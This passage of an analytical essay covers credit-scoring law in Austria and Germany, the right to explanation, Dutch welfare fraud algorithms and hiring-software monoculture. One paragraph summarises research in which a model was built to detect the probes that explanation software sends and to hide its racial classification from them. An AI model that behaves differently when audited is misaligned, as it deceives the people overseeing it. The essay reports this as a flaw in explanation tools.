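PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another bureau in May 2025. The bureau had denied making automated decisions. It had also claimed trade secrecy without specifying what was secret, and had not submitted the material despite repeated requests. Scores it had sent to companies in 2016 and 2018 came to light only during the proceedings. The court gave the bureau four weeks to explain itself, nearly six and a half years after the original complaint.

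Four months later the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided a complaint against the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy company. KSV1870 had scored a man automatically, and the energy company had then automatically refused to supply him based on that score. According to noyb (2025), the Vienna campaign group that represented him, the authority ordered an explanation and prohibited KSV1870 from scoring him again without his consent. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority accepted the refusal as necessary for a contract and reprimanded the energy company only for its lack of transparency. KSV1870 could not rely on the contract exception because it had no contract with the man, so the authority found its scoring unlawful. noyb expected both companies to appeal.

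Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), narrowed the right in June 2026. A man had asked a credit bureau for information after a mail-order company looked up his score in 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had ordered an explanation because scores like his were generally decisive. The higher court overturned that order because nobody had established that the company had made a particular decision about him, or how it had affected him, and the mere possibility was not enough. This is a sensible reading of Article 22, but it is hard on the people who most need the right, because a shopper who isn't offered payment by invoice may not realise that anyone has made a decision about them.

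German consumers face the same difficulty. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that courts in Bamberg and Bremen have ruled against SCHUFA's automated scoring. But another German court put the whole burden of proof on the consumer, reasoning that the bureau knows no more than she does about how its clients decide. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four cases brought by people seeking more information about their SCHUFA scores. The court in Dresden must now rehear the cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, writes that the test is whether a company's contract decision depended decisively on the score. SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reports that the judges made it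 easier for consumers to prove their case.

Germany has also been drafting a new legal basis for scoring, section 37a of its data protection act. The industry association Bitkom (2026) complained in February that the draft failed to create legal certainty and objected especially to an absolute ban on using address data.

SCHUFA replaced its score in March 2026, though no court had ordered it to. The new score adds up points for twelve published criteria, such as how long a person has had a bank account and whether they have missed payments, and people can check the sum themselves.

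### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

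Article 86 can apply even when a decision is not solely automated, such as when a loan officer refuses an applicant after seriously considering a score. The GDPR right may not apply in such cases. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so its main use will be in these mixed cases. It is weaker than the GDPR right because it binds the bank but not the bureau, and the bank may again not know how the bureau calculated the score.

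The right in Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and in practice the right will not take effect until then.

### Three kinds of explanation

Neither law says exactly what an explanation should look like. Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 500:

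score = 400 + 2 × income in thousands of euros + 10 × years at current address − 40 × missed payments

An applicant earns €45,000, has lived at her address for three years and has missed one payment. Her score is 400 + 90 + 30 − 40 = 480, so the lender refuses her application.

The lender could show her the formula. She could then redo the sum and, if the missed payment belongs to somebody else with the same name, see that correcting it would bring her score to 520. A model simple enough for people to follow in this way is called interpretable, and it needs no separate explanation.

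A feature attribution instead divides the result among the facts that produced it. The lender has to compare her with someone, and different comparisons can give different attributions that are all correct. Suppose applicants on average earn €50,000, have spent six years at one address and have missed 0.5 payments, which gives a score of 540. She scores 60 points less, losing 10 for income, 30 for her short time at her address and 20 for the missed payment, so her time at the address looks like the main problem. But if the lender compares her with a typical approved customer who earns €48,000, has stayed four years and has missed no payments, the gap is 56 points, and the missed payment accounts for 40 of them.

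With a complex model, the lender can't read each factor's contribution off a formula. One common method creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. That formula only approximates the model, and Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, warns that it may even rely on different variables. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can exploit this weakness. They built a model that classified defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone but switched to harmless variables whenever it received the artificial copies that explanation software generates. The software then attributed the model's decisions to those harmless variables.

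Outsiders who see only the scores have an even harder time. noyb gathered 28,000 scores that people had obtained from CRIF, one of Austria's largest credit bureaus. In noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries*, women average 547 and men 522, and the score rises by about 2.6 points per year of age, or about 104 points over 40 years. The article calls age the greatest influence, but also quotes noyb's founder, Max Schrems, as saying that address matters most and age only a little. The averages don't show which is right, because older people may also live at different kinds of address. Austria's Supreme Court has since ruled, according to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), that bureaus may not collect data from address publishers who process it for marketing. That challenge depended on where the data came from, so it could succeed without anyone knowing how the score weighted the data.

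A counterfactual, the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, describes a change that would have produced a different result. The applicant needs 20 more points, and the lender can truthfully tell her any of these things:

- With an income of €55,000, she would have scored 500.
- After five years at her address, she would have scored 500.
- With no missed payments, she would have scored 520.

The first might send her looking for a better job, and the second suggests waiting. Only the third gives her a reason to check whether the missed payment is hers. A lender that wants to avoid complaints about its records has a motive to mention her income instead. Langenbucher and Bauer criticise the judgment because a company that alone has access to the model can pick the most flattering explanation, and hardly anybody could tell. They want a neutral body, probably a public one, to inspect the model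 and produce explanations in a standard form. A simpler rule, requiring the lender to give one counterfactual for every fact that could have changed the outcome by itself, would already help in this example.

A credit bureau that supplies a score can say how much a missed payment lowered it, but the bureau may not know its client's pass mark, so it can't say whether the applicant would have got the contract without the missed payment.

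### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

An explanation might also help the reviewer who has to decide whether to follow the software. Experiments give only limited support for this.

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published one of the largest sets of experiments, with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some saw how the formula worked, and others saw only its estimates. Those who saw the workings of a formula with two factors were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing when the formula had made a large mistake, such as a badly wrong price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from the flat's odd features.

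Doctors did not do much better in a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were 73 percent accurate without help, and 11.3 percentage points less accurate with a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed heart failure whenever a patient was obese. When the researchers added images highlighting the areas the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, which was a clue that the model was unreliable.

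Language models write their explanations in fluent prose, which may make the problem worse. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

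Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more encouraging result in 2023, using mazes. People followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. This fits the other findings fairly well. An explanation helps if checking it takes less work than solving the problem again, and if the person has something to check it against. An applicant who knows she never missed a payment can check an explanation that says she did, but a loan officer with two minutes and no bank statements can't, however good the explanation is.

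None of these experiments involved applicants contesting real credit decisions. They are good evidence against relying on explanations to make reviewers vigilant, but they provide little evidence about how often an explanation helps someone win an appeal.

### Requiring models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the complex model is wrong in those cases, and one that always agreed with it could replace it. Busuioc applies this argument to government, where officials must give citizens reasons for what they do. They cannot do this if the reasons lie in a model that they don't understand or that a supplier keeps secret.

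Simple models are sometimes less accurate than complex ones, and nobody can know whether this is true for a given task without building both. A formula using two facts matched the accuracy of COMPAS. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO helped run a competition to explain complex models of loan repayment. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and found it about as accurate as the complex ones. Both of her examples favour simple models, because they use short tables of facts that people had already selected as relevant. But when Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data in 2015, several complex methods beat logistic regression, the readable formula that most lenders used.

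Using a simpler model may be worthwhile even if it costs the lender money. Suppose a complex model catches 20 more bad loans in every 10,000 applications. At the earlier figure of €5,000 per bad loan, the bank saves €100,000, or €10 per application. That is a significant amount for a large lender, but a legislature could reasonably decide that applicants' ability to find errors in their files is worth more. The balance might be different for a model that analyses medical scans, where a missed case can be fatal and a short list of facts can't describe the image.

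Rudin's proposals allow for this. One would prohibit a complex model only where an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder one would require anyone who introduces a complex model to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. The milder rule is easier to defend because it doesn't assume whether an interpretable model can match a complex one, but a company that prefers its complex model has little reason to try hard to build a good interpretable one. A regulator would need to let independent researchers build the interpretable model from the same data.

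The flat-price experiments count against one common argument for this proposal, that reviewers will catch more errors if they can see how a model works. The better argument is that the proposal would let people other than reviewers challenge the model. Anyone who reads the lender's formula above can see that one missed payment counts as much as €20,000 of yearly income, or four years at the same address. An applicant, a journalist or a member of parliament could say that this weighting is too harsh, and the lender would have to defend it.

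## Dutch welfare fraud detection and what openness showed

The public can't benefit from a readable model if nobody outside the organisation can see it. Dutch authorities have varied widely in how open they are about software used to detect errors and fraud in welfare claims. They kept two systems largely secret, gave a third to journalists after long negotiations, and built a fourth more or less in public.

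An authority can disclose a system's existence, purpose, code, data and test results, and what happened to the people it scored. *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2019) warned that releasing the source code often explains little. When a model learns from past cases, much of the code only sets out how it learns. The rules that produce a person's score are in the trained model, and even experts may be unable to follow them.

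### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score claims for the risk of mistakes, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. One factor was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, officials received the flagged files without any reason for the score. They therefore had to look for problems without knowing what had raised the suspicion. Under the rules of the time, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

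Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Officials also chose families to investigate in other ways, so the model was not the only cause. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports writes in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* that it remains unclear how large a role the model played.

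People discovered the fault through the model's outcomes. Parents told similar stories to lawyers and journalists, and members of parliament kept asking questions. Some parents who requested their own files got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In July 2020 the data protection authority, which can demand internal records, confirmed that the model had used nationality.

### SyRI

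SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) combined different agencies' records on matters such as tax, benefits, debts and housing to pick out people for fraud investigations. Its existence and purpose were public because a law authorised it. The model and its risk indicators were secret, and the government had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

Civil liberties groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life. The government had told the judges that SyRI did not use a self-learning model, but it would not show them the model because people who knew the indicators could adapt to them. The judges said they could not check the government's claim or whether SyRI discriminated. Agencies had used SyRI only in what officials called problem neighbourhoods.

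The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, so a law with better safeguards might have survived. The groups did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, because secrecy was a large part of what was wrong with the law, and they could show that from its text.

### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. Between 2017 and 2021, officials ranked everyone by score and selected about 1,000 people near the top each year. Some only had to hand in documents, but investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes to see who lived there.

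Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam gave them the trained model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead. But it had accidentally included the real records, without names, in the source code of the web file that displayed the charts.

The model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 facts about a person. Nobody could read it like a formula, so the reporters experimented on it. They made two copies of the data, recorded everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in it as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several facts at once, a migrant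 mother was more than five times as likely to be in the high-risk group as a single Dutch man.

The training data also contained too few young people. Only 52 of the records belonged to people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have contained about 880. This mattered because age affected the score more than anything else, and younger people got higher scores. The list of inputs was itself alarming, since it included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance.

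These experiments could not show how often the model was wrong about each group, because the city withheld the results of its past investigations. Parents may actually have had more irregularities in their files. Internal documents did show that the model was weak. Random checks found an irregularity in about 21 percent of cases, and the city's evaluation rated the model only 50 percent better than random selection. If that means 50 percent more successful investigations, then investigating 1,000 people selected by the model would have uncovered about 315 cases, compared with 210 under random selection. The other 685 people would have been investigated without any irregularity being found.

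Rotterdam had suspended the model before the journalists published in March 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center, external auditors found in 2021 that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data risked producing biased results. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the biases before launch by examining the categories of data and the history of Dutch welfare. This is convincing for language, an obvious stand-in for ethnicity, but less so for gender. The reporters had to run the working model on artificial records to discover that it flagged men slightly more often overall, even though recording the same person as a woman raised the score.

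### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam immediately sent the journalists everything they requested. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials were confident they had designed a fair system. They had begun work on Smart Check in 2019.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens every welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, an algorithm, was supposed to take over the screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more errors. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in its Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

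The developers chose an interpretable model called an explainable boosting machine. It adds up contributions from facts about a person, so staff can see how much someone's savings or number of addresses raised the score. The final version used 15 facts and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. The developers fitted it to 3,400 past investigations.

The city consulted its data protection officer, academics and the consultancy Deloitte, among others. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. Its members thought that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to Openresearch Amsterdam, a platform on which the city describes its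 projects, the developers used this advice to remove potentially discriminatory variables. The Participation Council could not stop the project. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had set for its start.

### Bias removed and bias returned

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the first model on eleven months of past applications. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. As their measure of fairness, the analysts chose the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

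By this measure the model was biased against foreigners. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures of 17.7 percent for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 percent for those with it. If the city had instead measured how often a flag was wrong, the model would have looked unfair to the Dutch, with 40 percent of their flags wrong against 33 percent for foreigners. The COMPAS dispute involved a similar conflict between measures. The model did not use nationality, but other facts can correlate with it, and the model was trained on investigations that caseworkers had chosen to start. Its readable formula showed what raised a score, but the analysts needed results for each group to learn whom it wrongly flagged.

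The analysts corrected the bias by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. Suppose the records cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The analysts could count the 40 Western applicants who needed investigating and the 40 non-Western applicants who did not as 1.25 cases each, and everyone else as five-sixths of a case. Each group would then have a weighted total of 50 who needed investigating and 50 who did not, making the model less likely to treat signs of a non-Western background as warnings.

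This nearly equalised the share of wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. In internal tests the new model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through it. Lighthouse Reports' findings on wrongful flags look like this:

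| | Nationality group with more wrongful flags | Sex with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30 percent | Men, by 14 percent |
| Reweighted model in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 percent |

In the pilot, Smart Check made mistakes in the same direction as the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. It also led to more investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags.

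The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low, and the city could have raised it. More than half of the cases in the training data needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and may be partly due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would mean about 98 of 800. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap that large in roughly one in six pilots. Chance becomes a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged many more people than this.

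Openresearch Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence, because it published its totals and code, but its comparison of the model with caseworkers is limited. It says the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

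Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended stopping. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months for testing. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and was forecast to save €2.4 million a year.

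The city gave applications back to the caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Without the tests on caseworkers, which authorities rarely run, the public would have learned only that the software was biased.

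### Arguments against disclosure

Officials often argue, as the government did over SyRI, that people will game a model once they know how it works. This argument is good for some inputs but poor for others. Claimants cannot change their age, and those who start declaring all their income to lower their score are doing what the authority wants. But someone who knows that savings above a certain amount trigger a check could move money to a relative. An authority can publish the list of inputs and the test results while showing the exact weights only to auditors. It can also check some people at random, since they cannot influence whether they are selected.

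Privacy is a more serious obstacle, as Rotterdam's accidental release shows. The European Parliamentary Research Service says outsiders may also be able to work backwards from a published model to the data used to build it. Amsterdam partly solved the problem by having officials run the journalists' tests on the real records and return only totals. The journalists had to trust the officials to do this honestly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A regulator with access to the records could run the same tests without having to trust the officials.

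Public agencies in the United States often cite trade secrets when they refuse to release information about their algorithms. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained government contracts for a fraud-detection product. The contracts listed validation tests, but when the group asked for the results, agencies stonewalled or called them proprietary or confidential. A public body can avoid this by insisting on a contract that lets it publish such results. Amsterdam's own staff developed Smart Check, so no supplier could object to publication.

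Hardly anyone reads technical disclosures. The public may need only a few expert readers, such as the reporters who examined COMPAS, but those readers are scarce. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the material for one city, and Feathers points out that journalists will not investigate every system. The public got a full account of Rotterdam's model six years after its launch.

Some critics object to these systems however openly an authority builds and tests them. De Zwart told reporters that Amsterdam had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", according to the Pulitzer Center. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on governments to prohibit risk profiling in social security, arguing that past records reflect discrimination that neither technical corrections nor human reviewers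 can reliably remove. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) would allow profiling under strict conditions. One condition is that the model be explainable, which rules out a model like Rotterdam's.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied bias tests for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She concluded that they can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks profiling should be possible in some cases, though it may not be worth doing. A ban on software would leave caseworkers' bias in place, so anyone who proposes one should say how officials would choose whom to investigate.

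### Public registers of algorithms

A public register is meant to give people the basic facts without their having to ask. The Dutch government opened its national Algorithm Register in December 2022, and authorities were still revising entries in 2026. An entry has fields for the system's purpose, its data, the human checks and any impact assessments.

Smart Check's entry is detailed, and it correctly marks the system as out of use. But the city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after ending the pilot, and left in the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and picks out applications better than staff do. The entry contains no pilot results and does not explain why the city stopped, so someone who relied on it would conclude that Amsterdam had dropped a system that worked.

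Amsterdam lists a system for enforcing holiday rental rules as an "impactful" algorithm, but the field for its impact assessment in the Algorithm Register is empty. Another entry, *Reexamining benefit recipients*, describes a risk model that a municipality uses only to invite people for an interview, after which an employee assesses their right to benefits. This offers limited reassurance, because Rotterdam's old model also only selected people, and those it selected faced intrusive investigations.

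Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form first published in 2021, with a short summary for the public and a longer technical part. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy, not legislation. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records published on the register. The month before, *The Guardian* had reported on a model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in claims for advance benefit payments. An internal assessment, released through a freedom of information request and not through the register, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

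Registers are worth having because people cannot challenge a system they have never heard of. But neither register would have revealed what went wrong in Amsterdam unless the city had volunteered its error rates. A stricter rule would require authorities to publish how many people a system flagged, what share of each group it flagged wrongly, and the same figures for the staff who did the job before. Authorities would have to add these results after launch and explain why when they stop using a system. An outside body would also need to check the entries, since even Amsterdam, which volunteered so much to journalists, left its own entries out of date.

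## Hiring software and the case for diversity

When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, its caseworkers went back to screening every welfare application themselves, but a large employer could hardly screen every job application by hand. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that positions at companies using the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022 attracted an average of 2,404 applications each. Software largely determined which of these applicants a recruiter would consider, and many employers buy such software from the same few vendors.

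Critics of hiring software often call for diversity in the systems, in their builders and data, or among the recruiters who check the results. The evidence for these demands is uneven.

### How the software sorts applicants

Some screening tools compare a CV with the job advertisement, but pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job and trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and in the standard version pymetrics recommended everyone above 0.5. In effect, the score measured resemblance to current staff, so applicants could score well for sharing anything those staff had in common, whether or not it made them good at the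 job.

Recruiters usually became involved only at this point. They chose whom to interview from the 58 percent of applicants the software recommended, and probably never looked at the rest. (Bommasani and co-authors could not see the employers' final decisions, so they infer this from the number of applications and from earlier research.) Recruiters therefore decided who got an interview but had no part in most rejections. A bank that approves loans automatically and has an officer sign each refusal does the reverse.

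### Five employers and one model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if every field contains the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term to systems that share only components, such as training data. They feared that the same people would get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with, a harm they called outcome homogenisation.

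Suppose the same people apply to five employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If they share one model and one threshold, they all reject the same people, so the chance is 1 in 2. Out of 320 applicants, all five employers would reject about 10 in the first case and 160 in the second. The 2022 paper measures homogenisation by dividing the observed share of applicants whom every employer rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. The result is 1 for the independent employers and 16 for those that share a model.

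The measure shows how far decisions coincide, and someone then has to find out why. A value above 1 does not prove that anyone made a mistake. For example, five careful recruiters working independently would all reject an applicant for a surgeon's job who had no medical degree.

The 2022 experiments used credit and census records, not job applications. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Overall accuracy was almost identical, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference. Results were mixed for models adapted from one large general-purpose model to several tasks. In the image tests, these models had fewer failures in common than models built from scratch on the same small dataset. Employers therefore can't assume that sharing a base model makes decisions uniform,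 or that building models separately makes them varied.

### How a better tool can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing a hiring algorithm can hurt employers as well as applicants. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a more accurate algorithm, which gives every buyer the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. They prove that under fairly mild conditions there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms will choose the algorithm, although together they would hire better people if neither did.

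A small example shows how this can happen. Three candidates would be worth €20,000, €10,000 and nothing to either firm. The recruiters' most likely ranking is the correct one, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, so they put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. For the algorithm, each wrong pair makes a ranking 0.465 times as likely, so the algorithm puts the best candidate first 59 percent of the time.

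| | Expected value of the hire to each firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | €12,415 |
| One firm uses the algorithm | €12,722 for that firm, €12,305 for the other |
| Both firms use the algorithm | €12,331 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but once both have switched, both are worse off than at the start. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires her. If the firms used separate groups of recruiters, both groups would have to underrate her for that to happen.

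The loss in this example is less than 1 percent, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first about 61 percent of the time. The theorem proves that the trap exists for recruiters of any ability, but not that it is large or that real employers are in it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a related model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

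### Real applicants and language models

The pymetrics records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, which let Bommasani and colleagues follow the same person from one employer to another. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If rejections had been independent across positions, at the average rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Among those who applied for ten, 4 percent got none, compared with almost nobody if rejections had been independent. Employers' use of the same model explains little of this difference, because few people applied to two employers that shared one. A likelier reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models scored the same performance.

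The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that rejections coincided no more than chance would predict. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so some of the excess in shared rejections among pymetrics applicants may reflect sound agreement about who was suitable. The researchers had no measure of suitability, so they could not check this.

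The researchers tested whether people could avoid total rejection by applying for more jobs. Pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers assumed that people applied for the kinds of job that similar applicants had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

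Employers now also use language models to read CVs. These models come from competing companies but can still reject the same applicants. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. The models dated from 2024 or earlier. The more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, so better models may make the problem worse.

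In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten newer models, all small enough to run on a single chip. Each model read a job advertisement and two short profiles and chose whom to interview. The researchers varied the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other applicant. Ten models with independent preferences would exclude about 1 percent of applicants, and ten identical models would exclude about half.

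The raw models, which had only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6 percent of applicants. After post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, the figure was 17.3 percent. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which employers would welcome. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1 percent of applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5 percent of those aged 22 to 35. An employer who tested any one of these models might have found a modest age bias without knowing that its competitors' models shared it. The profiles contained much less information than real CVs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to actual hiring.

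### The reply to the critics

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that these exclusion rates measure the wrong thing. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem.) They argue that what matters to applicants is who ends up with a job, and that the number of jobs does not depend on how employers rank people. If each of the five employers above hires 20 of the 320 applicants, then 100 people find work and 220 do not, whether the employers share a model or use five different ones. Separate models would put more people in work only if every employer hired everyone above a fixed score, which assumes that there are extra jobs to fill.

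This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it is less comforting to the 160 people whom the shared model rejects. They will be rejected again next month if neither the model nor their data changes, while under separate models different people would be unlucky at different times. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared model can change too, since companies often experiment with their algorithms. They also point out that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one shared ranking than in the combined effect of many.

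They accept that varied systems have one real advantage, which is that different models contain different information. A single system that combined all the models' rankings could keep this advantage, but they doubt whether rival companies could build one in practice.

Kim and colleagues also simulated who would get the jobs, using their own ratings of the CVs as the standard. Employers hired the best people when they all used the newest models, even though those models made similar mistakes. Employers did worse with a mixture of older and weaker models. Among the markets that used language models, the worst results came when everyone shared one randomly chosen model. Sharing a model did benefit some applicants. Those who got offers tended to get several and could choose the job they liked most, and people with time to send 30 applications had a smaller advantage over those who sent one.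 Employers therefore have little reason to buy a poor model for the sake of variety, but the case for variety is stronger among models of similar quality.

### Who builds the software, and from what data

People often blame biased software on the programmers, most of whom are men and few of whom, in the United States, are Black or Latino. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) compared this explanation with the alternative that the data are to blame, in an experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. About four-fifths of the engineers were taking an intensive university course, and the rest were freelancers. All of them had to predict people's scores in a mathematics test from the kind of facts that appear on a job application. The engineers applied their programs to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions.

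The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups:

- The first received training data from an unrepresentative selection of people, much as a bank's records cover only the applicants it approved.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for such gaps.

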